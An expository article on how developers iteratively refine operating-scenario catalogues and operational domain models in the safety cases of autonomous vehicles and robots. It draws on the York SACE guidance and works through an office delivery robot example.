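# Iterative refinement of operating scenario definitions in the safety assurance of autonomous vehicles and robots

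## Operating scenarios, and why the first list of them is incomplete

An autonomous vehicle or robot chooses its own actions in places that its developers do not control. Before it enters service, the developers define the situations it will have to handle, called operating scenarios, then analyse each one for danger and test the machine against it. In an open environment such as a city street, the first list of scenarios always leaves some out, so developers revise the definitions as they learn from simulation, road tests and service what else the machine can meet. This revision is called iterative refinement, and much of the argument that the machine is safe depends on it.

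That argument is formally called a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from the University of York, follows common usage and defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer who describes that environment badly therefore has a weak case, however good the tests are. Regulators now ask for such cases. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

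### Scene, scenario and operating domain

In one scenario, a car drives towards a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights while a pedestrian walks towards the same crossing from the side. This example comes from de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, and Hawkins and colleagues reuse it in the York guidance.

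A snapshot of that street at one instant is a scene, which includes the road, the weather, the car, the pedestrian and the relationships among them. A scenario develops through several scenes, starting from an initial one and driven by actions and events. For example, the car brakes and stops, the pedestrian walks across, and the car pulls away. An operating scenario is a sequence of actions and events, in a described environment, that the machine may take part in while doing its task.

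A scenario category is a qualitative class of scenarios, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at a crossing without signals" or "another vehicle cuts in", whatever the speeds and distances. De Gelder and colleagues reserve the word "scenario" for descriptions with numbers in them and call everything else a category, but most writers use "scenario" for both. Developers analyse and test the system against a catalogue, which is a maintained collection of these definitions. Categories may overlap, which complicates counting them. A crossing in heavy rain, for example, can belong to both a crossing category and a rain category.

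The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as kinds of road, places, weather and hours of the day. Hawkins and colleagues use a broader term, the operational domain model (ODM), for the same thing in any autonomous system, including cars and office robots. The domain records that crossings, pedestrians and rain exist where the machine operates, and the scenarios describe what happens among them. Sources differ on where the domain ends and the scenarios begin. *Defining operating scenarios*, a guidance page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives the example of a self-driving car whose operating environment could be the City of York inside its outer ring road, while its scenarios limit driving to certain weather and hours. The European Union's definition of the ODD would include those limits in the domain.

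### The crossing in words, in ranges and in numbers

Safety experts at the start of a project need scenarios written in sentences they can discuss, while a simulator needs a value for every variable. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) identifies these requirements as contradictory and proposes three levels of description to meet them. A functional scenario is described in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

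| Level | The crossing | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a crossing without signals on a two-lane road. A pedestrian approaches it on foot and has priority. | Early concept, hazard analysis |
| Logical | Car speed 4 to 14 m/s; walking speed 0.5 to 2.5 m/s; the pedestrian sets off when the car is 1 to 5 s from the crossing | Technical requirements |
| Concrete | Car speed 8 m/s; walking speed 1 m/s; the pedestrian sets off when the car is 2.5 s away, which is 20 m | One run in a simulator or on a track |

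The concrete values come from de Gelder and colleagues; the ranges in the logical row are only illustrative. Menzel and colleagues also allow a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each range and conditions that link parameters, such as requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it overtakes. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) explains that some later work adds a fourth level between functional and logical, a machine-readable description without fixed values. The discussion below needs only the three original levels.

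The numbers chosen for a test determine what it can reveal. In the test that de Gelder and colleagues describe, the car starts 60 m before the crossing and has to reach a point 20 m beyond it. The pedestrian starts 6 m from the middle of the road and walks at a fixed speed regardless of the car. If the car never brakes, it reaches the crossing 2.5 s after the pedestrian sets off. A pedestrian walking at 1 m/s is then still about a metre short of the car's path, so there is no collision. At 2 m/s, the speed that de Gelder and colleagues suggest for someone who sees the car and hurries, the car hits the pedestrian, even though both runs belong to the same functional scenario.

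The pass criteria matter as much. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the first version of the ISO 21448 standard in defining a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. If the only criterion were "no collision", the car that never brakes would pass at a walking speed of 1 m/s. German traffic law supplies a stricter criterion. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) uses the signs at the crossing and the pedestrian's position to derive the legal requirement that the car stop. The derivation relies on the assumption that a person close to a crossing intends to use it. A catalogue based on this assumption has no entry for somebody who stands there waiting for a friend.

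### Where the first catalogue comes from

Experts traditionally wrote the list of scenarios. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, say experts are good at identifying difficult or unlikely situations, but call their way of working "more creative than systematic" and see no guarantee that it finds every combination. They proposed putting the knowledge into a form that a computer can combine, drawing on the official road-building guidelines, the description of what the system is supposed to do, and experts' knowledge of how real streets depart from the guidelines. The method therefore still depends on people to remember, for example, that the paint on a crossing wears off even if it was applied according to the guidelines.

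The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, DGITM, sorts the sources of a catalogue into four in DGITM's *Generation, feeding and enrichment of scenarios* (2022):

- the design of the system, which yields the ordinary situations of its intended use, including those that show it obeys the traffic rules;
- accident records;
- risk analysis, in which analysts work systematically from possible dangers to causes and from causes to dangers;
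- driving, on real roads or in simulation, before and after the system enters service.

Each has its own gaps. The French accident database VOIESUR, built from the accidents of 2011, represents motorways well but towns less well, because pedestrians and cyclists in towns produce other kinds of accident. Accident records also describe the failures of human drivers. They leave out near-accidents that a driver and another road user avoided through some interaction, which at the crossing could be a glance or a wave of the hand. DGITM points out that these near-accidents could become real accidents once there is no driver.

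Recorded driving fills some of these gaps. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how analysts find concrete scenarios in the data from a test drive and assign each to a logical scenario in the catalogue, or create a new logical scenario if none fits. But this method can add only what occurred during recording, and dangerous situations are rare.

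Regulations supply the remaining entries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the law under which fully automated vehicles obtain approval in the EU, has an annex that shows manufacturers how to derive scenarios from the ODD by pairing objects with events. For pedestrians, the events are crossing the road inside a crosswalk, crossing outside one, and walking on the pavement or shoulder. The response to either kind of crossing is to yield, decelerate or stop. The Commission adds that the parameters of critical scenarios, which involve unexpected conditions or the system's limitations, should not be limited to values already found in databases, so a scenario might include a pedestrian who runs faster than any on record.

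Official lists of scenarios are short. DGITM's *What is the contribution of lists of functional scenarios* (2024) puts the EU's minimum set at about ten scenarios and a 2018 list from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, at about fifty. At a seminar on 5 September 2024, DGITM asked French administrations and technical organisations to imagine functional scenarios, and their lists went beyond the existing ones. One seminar is modest evidence, and a scenario that a specialist can imagine does not necessarily matter. Still, it shows that informed people can easily add to lists that others equally informed had considered a reasonable minimum. DGITM warns against treating safe responses to a regulator's list as a demonstration of safety, since the manufacturer remains responsible for everything reasonably foreseeable.

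### Known and unidentified scenarios

Hawkins and colleagues show the problem in a diagram. The largest area holds every scenario possible in the real world. A smaller area within it holds the scenarios that people know about, and an orange boundary marks the scope of the ODM. The known area and the ODM only partly overlap. The overlap, shown in green, holds the identified scenarios in which the machine will operate. The rest of the area inside the boundary, shown in red, holds scenarios that can happen to the machine in normal service but that nobody has identified.

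Nobody analyses a scenario in the red region, so nobody mitigates its risks. Suppose the catalogue for the crossing includes people who walk straight across, but not someone who drops a bag halfway and turns back for it. The car may well cope, since software that handles one pedestrian often handles another, but nobody has checked, and the safety case doesn't cover it.

Developers can shrink the red region by identifying more scenarios or by tightening the ODM, for instance by keeping the car off streets with unsignalled crossings. Neither removes the region altogether in an open environment, which is partly why Hawkins and colleagues also want the machine to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events no one planned for.

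The car industry has a related division in ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard deals with hazards that arise without any component failing, as when a camera in perfect working order misses a pedestrian against low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
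| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

For area 2, the developer has to identify the scenarios and deal with them, and accident records help. For area 3, the standard requires a process that detects dangerous scenarios unknown at design time, and DGITM describes driving campaigns as the usual way to detect them.

The red region of the York diagram corresponds to SOTIF areas 3 and 4 together, within the limits of the ODM. The SOTIF division is useful because it recognises that many unknown scenarios are harmless, so a long list of discoveries need not mean a dangerous machine. It is less helpful in advance, because nobody can tell whether a scenario belongs in area 3 or area 4 until somebody has identified it, and by then it is no longer in either area.

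### Why nobody can finish the list in advance

Hawkins and colleagues rule out an exhaustive detailed specification for a complex, open environment, such as an urban street, because the set of scenarios is too large. A description of the crossing might include ten parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, the moment they set off, their starting place, their height, the lane width, the light, the rain, the road's grip, and the position of a parked van that may hide them. With only five values for each parameter, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, concrete scenarios. At 20 seconds each, they fill more than six years of simulated time. Adding a second pedestrian with their own speed, starting moment, starting place and height raises the count to 6.1 billion scenarios, or nearly 3,900 years.

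Simulations can run in parallel, so a large company could work through the first of those counts. The bigger difficulty is that five values per parameter is a coarse grid, and a finer one does not always help. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments by Mori and colleagues that estimated how a neural network for perception behaved between the tested points. Making the grid finer reduced the errors in these estimates only down to a certain spacing.

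The larger difficulty is that somebody chose the ten parameters, and the count takes them as given. If wet leaves on the crossing matter, or a pedestrian who walks backwards while filming a friend, no number of runs over those ten will reveal it. DGITM distinguishes two such kinds of gap when it compares a catalogue with outside data. A newly found scenario may need a value that the catalogue lacks, or it may be impossible to describe because a whole axis of description is missing. Computing power helps with missing values once the developer knows the axis, but a missing axis usually has to come from outside the catalogue.

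Hawkins and colleagues therefore write that scenario definition "should be an iterative process" in which developers refine the scenarios as they understand the scenario space better. They name simulation and field-based validation tests as the main sources of that understanding. They also recommend having a range of experienced stakeholders review the scenarios, and checking the catalogue against field data from systems in operation to see whether it contains every scenario those systems met.

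The York guidance states that an exhaustive specification is impossible on an urban street, but a few pages later its template for the safety argument includes a claim that developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant operating scenarios. Elsewhere Hawkins and colleagues ask only for scenarios that are "sufficiently complete", which is the only standard a developer could honestly claim to meet. That standard leaves open how much is sufficient. Developers can partly answer this by measuring coverage, and by tracking what each round of simulation and driving added to the catalogue and whether the additions are becoming rarer.

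## The refinement loop, worked through on an office delivery robot

Hawkins and colleagues recommend iteration in the York guidance but do not specify what a single round involves. Two of them, Osborne and Hawkins, do so in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, where they arrange the work as a spiral and apply it to robots that carry small packages around a building at the University of York. An office is a much easier place to operate than a street, since it has a floor plan, no rain and no traffic, so the case is small enough to follow from the first concept to the choice of sensors and beyond.

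### The four steps of one turn

The spiral revolves around the context of safe operation, which is the description of the use for which developers argue that a machine is safe. Osborne and Hawkins divide it into the ODM, the machine's autonomous capabilities (what it can do without a person) and its operating scenarios. One turn has four steps:

1. The team makes design decisions. At first these amount to a concept, and later they include the choice of sensors and the software architecture.
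2. The team updates the context of safe operation with whatever those decisions changed or revealed.
3. Analysts examine the ODM, capabilities and scenarios together for ways in which the machine could cause harm.
4. The team writes or revises the safety requirements, and identifies conditions under which the machine must work within tighter limits.

The new requirements call for further design decisions, which start the next iteration. Osborne and Hawkins based the loop's structure on the spiral model of software development that Barry Boehm published in 1988.

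They use the example of a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks to explain why the three elements belong together. Suppose the shuttle's front LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, stops working. An analyst who knows only the shuttle's capabilities can't say how dangerous that is. The danger depends on what else is on the road and in the air, which the ODM records, and on whether the shuttle is at a junction or a pedestrian crossing at the time, which the scenarios describe.

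The same dependence applies to changes on paper. If the York team extended the ODM to include evening work, a camera that relies on the ceiling lights might become useless, so the team would have to reassess the robots' capabilities. The scenarios would also have to include meeting a cleaner with a trolley in a dark corridor. If the team instead gave the robots the ability to use the lift, the ODM would have to include the lift car and the gap at its door, and the scenarios would have to include people walking out as a robot drives in. Osborne and Hawkins therefore require developers to reassess the other two elements whenever one changes. They criticise existing practice for specifying each element in isolation and at inconsistent levels of detail.

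Under this rule, a re-check can itself lead to a change, which calls for another re-check, and nothing in the method guarantees that the process settles quickly. A small team with one building can probably manage this, but it would be harder for a carmaker where a different department is responsible for each of the three descriptions.

### How much to write down at the start

Osborne and Hawkins compare two ways of filling in the ODM. One is to list every object the machine could conceivably meet and sort the objects into a taxonomy by type, dimensions, colour, texture and opacity. People would have entries for height, build, age, clothing and headgear. If we assume 20 kinds of furniture, five sizes, ten colours, four textures and three degrees of transparency, an office has 12,000 possible descriptions of furniture, not counting differences in lighting.

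The length of such a list is one problem. Another is that each entry tends to become a requirement that the robot detect and classify the thing described, and these requirements then determine which sensors the team buys and what data it collects to train its algorithms. Osborne and Hawkins warn that the team may over-engineer the robot for distinctions that don't affect safety, or over-fit the algorithms so that they perform well on the listed examples and poorly on anything else.

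They prefer to start with a coarse model instead. The first ODM for an office contains little more than moving objects, living or mechanical, and static ones such as furniture, walls, floors and doors. At this point the team can say that the robot must detect objects to keep its distance from them. The team doesn't decide whether the robot must also recognise what the objects are until analysis gives a reason to.

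Osborne and Hawkins use moisture to show why waiting helps. The danger may come from water on the floor, whether from rain or a spilt drink, or from droplets on a lens, so adding rainfall to the model at the start may not capture it. Nobody can say which matters until the team has chosen the tyres and the camera, so the entry stays as "moisture" until then. The team then puts its effort into describing conditions that pose a known risk.

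The words "known risk" create a difficulty. Osborne and Hawkins hold that the model need only be as detailed as the analysis requires, while the analysis must always be complete. But analysts work from the model, and if it is coarse they can miss the hazard that would have prompted them to add detail. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples, although they offer them as advice on granularity. If an ODM contains "wall" and "door" without the material, analysts can miss that LiDAR may fail to detect translucent ones. If an ODM for a shuttle bus contains only "people", they can miss the differences between children and adults. Elsewhere, Hawkins and colleagues estimate that a robot that drives into a person standing still might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones. An analyst who reads "people" and pictures an adult will record a minor injury and so have little reason to refine the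 model.

A coarse model derived from the robot's tasks also misses encounters with features of the environment that have nothing to do with its job. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, call these "non-mission interactions" and argue that conventional hazard methods do not help analysts find them. A delivery robot's tasks involve a sender, a receiver and a package, so a model based on those tasks would omit a wet umbrella drying in the corridor.

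Starting coarse is still the better strategy, because an exhaustive list takes more work and still contains only what its writers thought of. The generic template that Osborne and Hawkins provide also gives the coarse model some initial structure. It has places for the size, material and type of static objects and for the brightness, angle and colour temperature of light, so an analyst who works through it will at least consider what a door is made of. The team still depends on somebody who knows the building to think of children or umbrellas.

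### The first turn: use cases and a blind corner

The robots in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) work in a building with three floors of offices, laboratories and meeting rooms, an atrium where visitors arrive, and a large goods lift. A building management system controls the doors, the lift and the lighting. A central server assigns jobs, but each robot controls its own movements. According to the Institute for Safe Autonomy's *Working in harmony with robots*, the plan was to begin with one robot, made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts, in a limited part of the building. James Hilder, who was developing the robots, still called the safety case "hugely complicated". One of his examples was how a robot and a person approaching each other decide who goes which way.

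The first turn of the spiral started from the concept that anyone in the building could call a robot and send a package with it. The team had not yet chosen any hardware, so it could describe the robot's capabilities only in general terms, as sensing its surroundings, understanding them, deciding and acting. The ODM contained rooms, corridors, stairs and the lift, with their walls, floors and doors. It limited operation to some part of the working day and prohibited the stairways and the toilets. Osborne and Hawkins point out that customers impose such prohibitions, and that any safety benefit may be accidental.

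The scenarios came from use cases, which are short descriptions of a task from the user's point of view. The four use cases were requesting a robot, loading the package, travelling to the destination and unloading. Travelling had six exception cases, in which something interferes with the normal course of the task: a moving object in the path, a static object, a forbidden zone, a ride in the lift, a doorway and a blind corner. There were also preconditions, such as enough battery charge.

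Even one scenario becomes unwieldy when written out as text. Osborne and Hawkins list twelve conditions that may apply while the robot follows a planned path, from bad lighting to a fault in the robot, joined by "and/or". The team instead drew the scenarios as activity diagrams, which are flow charts that mark each point where the robot needs a piece of information or has to make a choice.

The diagrams are the raw material for Decision Safety Analysis, the method that Osborne and colleagues introduce in their 2022 paper. Analysts first identify the features of the environment that bear on a decision, and then the options open to the machine. They combine each option with the real state of the world and with the state recorded in the machine's internal model, which may be wrong. They work out what would happen in each case, and finally look for ways to prevent the harmful outcomes. A robot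 can change only its speed and direction, so at a blind corner, with a static object in its path, it has four options:

| | Same path, same speed | Same path, slower | Another route | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner exists and is in the robot's model | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Corner exists but is missing from the model | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, though the model is wrong | Safe but inefficient |
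| No corner, but the model contains one | Safe, with a planning bug | Safe, with a planning bug | Safe, with a planning bug | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop |
| No corner, and none in the model | Correct | Safe, with a planning bug | Not listed | Not listed |

Osborne and colleagues list fourteen of the sixteen combinations and derive six requirements from them. For instance, when the robot approaches a blind corner, it must slow to 0.25 m/s and give warning with sound and light. The building management system must enforce lower speeds near such corners.

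That last requirement works only for corners that appear on a plan of the building. A bag left against the side of a desk can block the robot's sensors just as a wall does, but the building management system has no record of the bag. Osborne and colleagues therefore want the robot to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, when it cannot measure as far in some direction as it normally can from that spot. Examining the blind corner scenario more closely showed that the robot needed a new capability and information about the building's layout to support it.

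Some of the ratings are open to dispute. The first two rows rate stopping and waiting as safe but inefficient. Hawkins and colleagues analyse a similar decision, for a robot that meets an object in its path, and rate the same option as a possible obstruction hazard. The difference matters because Osborne and colleagues drop safe outcomes from further analysis. If a stationary robot can block a corridor that people need in an emergency, rating the outcome "safe" leaves that hazard unexamined for that turn of the loop.

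The next tool for the hazardous outcomes is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic search for deviations. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than" to each element of a design, and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. For the question "is there a blind corner in the path?", "late" means that the robot gets the right answer when it's already in the corner. The York team ran a targeted HAZOP, which covers only the points in the diagrams that can contribute to a hazardous outcome.

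Osborne and colleagues then checked whether their selective analysis had missed anything. The decision analysis and targeted HAZOP had produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. A full HAZOP of every point in the diagrams took a great deal of time and ran to 834 lines, but it added no requirement for the robots. This is good evidence that the short method loses little compared with the long one. But both methods used the same diagrams, so the result doesn't show that either found everything. Osborne and colleagues warn that analysts can miss critical interactions if the ODM lacks a key element of the environment, and in that case the full HAZOP would miss them too.

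By the end of the first iteration, the team had requirements for a minimum distance between the robot and anything else, and for detecting moving objects within a set range. It had also identified a need to detect certain static objects, which might be difficult with the available sensors.

### The second turn: a box, a chair and a transparent container

The team now chose the sensors, operating system and detection algorithms, so it could replace the general description of the capabilities with a specific one. It took values for the angle, brightness and colour temperature of the light from the detailed building plans. It also added a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container to the ODM, which had so far described furniture only in general terms.

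A clear container can be hard to detect because laser light can pass straight through it. A chair can be hard to detect because a scanner that measures in a single horizontal plane may register the central column and miss the legs that stick out below it. Osborne and Hawkins do not say why the box was difficult.

For this iteration's safety analysis, the team tested in a laboratory whether the sensors could detect the three objects in darkness and under light of different levels, colour temperatures and angles. No single sensor detected all three objects in every lighting condition. In darkness, the robot needed at least the LiDAR and what Osborne and Hawkins call the "Point Cloud" to detect static objects. A point cloud is a set of measured positions in three dimensions, here presumably from a depth camera. These two sources became the minimum equipment list, the sensors without which the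 robot may not operate in the dark.

The result justifies the second turn, because a team that stopped after the first might have bought one good sensor and met a requirement to "detect static objects" by testing it on whatever furniture was in the laboratory. "Static objects" became a box, a chair and a container because people in the HAZOP knew the weaknesses of sensors, and an object that nobody suspected would have been left out of the tests. Osborne and Hawkins give no detection rates, and three objects are a small sample for deciding the minimum equipment needed to detect all static objects in a building. A glass door or a thin metal table leg might need a different pair of sensors.

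### Eleven lux and the reduced ODM

The tests also identified combinations of conditions that take the robot outside its ODM. The robot may not have to stop when this happens. Osborne and Hawkins define a reduced ODM as a tighter set of operating limits within which the machine can continue safely after a fault or a change in its surroundings. They adapted the idea from a proposal by Colwell and colleagues for automated cars, which dealt with vehicle faults, and added environmental changes as triggers.

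Osborne and Hawkins use light as their worked example. Offices usually have several hundred lux at desk height, and they set the robot's boundary at 11 lux, without explaining how they chose it. If the lamps fail, leaving the light at or below that level, and the infrared camera fails at the same time, they describe the robot as effectively "blind". That seems too strong if the LiDAR still works. But if the infrared camera supplies the point cloud, the robot has lost half of its minimum equipment for the dark and may fail to detect at least one of the three difficult objects.

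The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the health of the infrared camera and the state of the lamps. Osborne and Hawkins call the lamps "streetlights", but their diagram shows office LED lights in the same place. This suggests that they adapted the example from an outdoor machine. They generally advise monitoring the condition that matters instead of its cause. A sensor that detects a covered lens is more useful than a rain forecast, and it also detects a lens covered by a coat sleeve.

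Suppose the light drops and the robot switches to a lower maximum speed. Something must then confirm that it has slowed down, and the team has to decide what happens if it hasn't. The robot also has to return to normal when the light improves. On a day with fast-moving clouds, the light may cross 11 lux repeatedly, and the robot would speed up or slow down each time. Osborne and Hawkins call for hysteresis, meaning different thresholds for entering and leaving the restricted state. The robot might slow down at 11 lux, for example, and speed up again only above 15.

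These complications are also new operating scenarios: the lights fail while the robot is halfway along a corridor, the robot fails to slow down, or the lights come back on as somebody steps out of an office. The reduced ODM limits the robot's exposure to danger but adds scenarios to the catalogue. Monitoring also requires equipment that the design did not yet include, which led to a third turn of the loop.

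Hawkins and colleagues call the same idea a "reduced operating domain" and consider what else a developer could restrict. A self-driving car that encounters emergency roadworks could keep driving itself at a lower maximum speed. It could instead keep its speed but only hold the lane, leaving the rest to the driver, or it could apply both restrictions. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to define or revise many of these restrictions late, after studying how components can fail.

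### Where the loop sits in the York guidance

SACE has eight stages, and the spiral runs through most of them. The first defines the ODM, capabilities and scenarios, and the second identifies the hazardous scenarios. The third sets out how the machine should behave to be safe, and the fourth turns that into requirements. The last four cover design, hazardous failures, operation outside the ODM and verification. Hawkins and colleagues connect every stage to a thread labelled "Feedback and Iterate", so work at any stage can reopen an earlier one. In their example, engineers checking the design discover a hazard that nobody had noticed. They go back to the second stage to add it, and then have to revisit the requirements that depend on it.

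A team may also have to revisit earlier work because of the parts it buys, which matters for a robot made largely of off-the-shelf components. The team may derive a requirement for a sensor and then find that no sensor on the market fully meets it. Hawkins and colleagues say the team would then change the design, perhaps by adding a second component, and rewrite the requirements to match. They insist that the team be able to trace each rewritten requirement to the requirements one level above it, and ultimately to the safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole machine must behave to be safe. If the team kept no such record, a series of reasonable compromises could remove a protection that nobody had decided to give up.

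In the spiral, a design decision starts each new turn, whereas in SACE new information from any stage can start one. The SACE trigger suits scenario refinement better, because a surprising test result may show that a scenario is badly described even if nobody intends to change the design.

Neither account covers the robot once it is in service. Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to activities before deployment and leave later ones to "operational safety management", even though the top claim in their safety argument covers the machine's entire operational life. Before deployment, field data can come only from trials or from other machines. Suppose that six months after the York robot starts work, someone installs a mirrored cabinet beside the lift and the robot's sensors misjudge the distance to it. Someone would then need to update the ODM, analyse the scenario and revise the requirements,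 as already described. But SACE does not specify who must notice the cabinet, how soon they must report it, or whether the robot may continue to operate in the meantime. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), an overview of the York methods, lists maintaining safety through life among the issues that still need work.

### One application, and some later ones

Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have demonstrated the approach in only one application. They built all their models by hand, and they say the method depends on an integration with ordinary safety engineering that does not yet exist. Osborne and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they had tried Decision Safety Analysis on only one robot system in a controllable environment. They planned to extend it to outdoor operation, to several robots at once and to robots that work alongside people on a shared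 task.

The York case shows that a team can carry out the loop and that a second pass can produce something useful that the first did not. It can't show that the loop finds more than another method would, because no second team analysed the same robot in a different way. The people who ran the trial had also devised the method, so engineers who know it only from the published description might produce a different list of difficult objects.

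Most later work concerns SACE as a whole and tests the spiral only indirectly. In 2024, McDermid and colleagues reported wider experience with AMLAS, York's companion method for machine-learning components, than with SACE, and said their approach was not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes a more demanding use of SACE, in a fast-paced defence demonstrator programme where engineers designed the vehicle with computer models. The programme based its safety work on those models and drew on SACE for the autonomous aspects, which is close to the integration that Osborne and Hawkins said was missing.

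In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) derived SACRED, a seven-step method, from SACE. After first identifying hazards, analysts discuss the results with the people who operate the system, for example by interviewing train drivers, and read reports of past incidents. If they find a new source of hazard, they update the ODM and repeat the hazard identification and interviews with it. This is a sensible way to improve a coarse first model, because experienced drivers know things about their line that a generic template does not contain. But Hunter and colleagues applied the method to a driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn that exists only as a concept, so they could not test a train against the scenarios.

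*Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), a follow-up study that also used a hypothetical train, examines which surroundings an ODM should describe. Decisions in the cab depend on information from signalling staff, who in turn rely on dispatchers with their own sources. A model limited to what a camera on the front of the train can detect would leave out the signalling staff, the dispatchers and their sources.

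## The changes made to a catalogue, and the work each one sets off

The York team split the broad entry "furniture" in its model of the office into a cardboard box, a chair on castors and a transparent container, because these differed in ways that mattered to the sensors. Teams also revise catalogues in other ways, and each kind of revision creates different work for the people who analyse and test the machine. The table gives an example of each. The examples of the door and the children come from Hawkins and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

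| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add a category | Pedestrian crosses from one side to the other | The same entry, plus a new one: pedestrian turns back halfway |
| Split a category | Shuttle bus meets people | Shuttle bus meets adults; shuttle bus meets children |
| Merge two categories | Pedestrian crosses from the left; pedestrian crosses from the right | Pedestrian crosses, with the side as a parameter |
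| Add a parameter | Robot approaches a door | Robot approaches a door, with its material (wood, metal, translucent) as a parameter |
| Widen a range | Walking speed 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | Speed 0.5 to 6 m/s, to include runners |
| Re-estimate a distribution | 2% of pedestrians hurry | 6% of pedestrians hurry |
| Correct the expected behaviour | Car must not hit the pedestrian | Car must give way to the pedestrian |
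| Move the ODM boundary | Car may use every street inside the ring road | Car may not enter pedestrianised streets |
| Retire an entry | Van blocks a pedestrianised street | Entry moves to the analysis of operation outside the ODM, with the date and reason |

Only some of these revisions bring new situations into the catalogue. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff et al., 2026) defines a scenario class, its term for a category, as a set of concrete scenarios that share some characteristics but can differ in others. The number of classes has to be finite and manageable, although each usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. Splitting a category divides a set and merging two categories joins their sets, so neither adds a concrete scenario to the catalogue. Splitting can therefore make a catalogue much longer without covering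 any new situations. Adding a category or widening a range does bring in new scenarios.

Splitting a scenario lets analysts set different requirements for children and adults. Merging scenarios lets them pool data. If a team has 40 recorded crossings from the left and 25 from the right, it can estimate one distribution of walking speeds from all 65, provided people walk at similar speeds in both directions. The merged scenario must keep the side as a parameter, because a pedestrian who steps off the near kerb reaches the car's path sooner.

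Adding a parameter is harder to classify. The scenario "robot approaches a door" always included translucent doors, but an analyst who read it probably pictured a wooden one, and the simulator had to use some material. A parameter for the door's material doesn't change which situations the scenario covers, but it leads people to examine more of them.

A new distribution can change the estimated risk without changing the result of any test. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe estimating risk by multiplying the probability of a crash in each scenario by the crash's consequences and the scenario's frequency, then summing over the ODD. Suppose a car hits one in a million pedestrians who walk normally and one in 10,000 who hurry. If 2% of pedestrians hurry, there are about 3.0 collisions per million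 crossings (0.98 + 2.00). If 6% hurry, the estimate more than doubles to about 6.9 (0.94 + 6.00), although the car behaves the same way.

Correcting the expected behaviour changes the verdicts on old tests. Menzel and colleagues derive that behaviour from the functional or logical scenario or from the system description, so an error in any of these can carry over into the tests. If the team has kept full recordings of its simulations, it can judge them against the corrected behaviour without rerunning them.

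Developers can expand or tighten the ODM boundary. Guidance from the University of York recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios and expanding the domain as continuous validation increases confidence. Developers also tighten the boundary after a bad experience, as they did with flooded roads. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's example of a tight limit, the car stays out of all pedestrianised areas, even at hours when other vehicles may enter them.

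Once that limit is in force, the team should still keep the entry for a van blocking a pedestrianised street, because a wrong map or a police diversion could put the car there. Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that the machine remains safe outside its operating context, and the entry should move to that analysis.

### How fine to make the entries

A coarse model can hide hazards, and a very detailed one has too many combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues keep "door" as one element and specify its material, but they make "children" and "adults" separate elements. They expect the right choice to vary with the operating context.

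Each finer distinction between states adds rows to the York decision tables, and every row needs a judgement. For the blind corner, two real states, two states in the robot's model and four options gave 16 rows. If the states are "nobody in the path", "adult" and "child", there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Hawkins and colleagues also mention wet floors, on which a robot brakes less effectively. Distinguishing wet from dry doubles the number of states to six, and the table grows to 144 rows. In general, *n* states and four options give 4*n*² rows.

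Some of the additional rows are useful. One covers a child in the path whom the robot has mistaken for an adult, which cannot be recorded in a table that lists only "person".

However, the robot does not always need to make the distinctions that analysts make. Analysts have to consider children separately to find out what speed is safe near them. The team can then require the robot to pass everyone at that speed, so it only has to detect people, not judge their age. Deliveries take longer, but the team avoids the problem that Osborne and Hawkins warn about, in which every entry in the model becomes something the machine must classify. Finer categories also affect estimates of completeness, because more categories will have no recorded examples.

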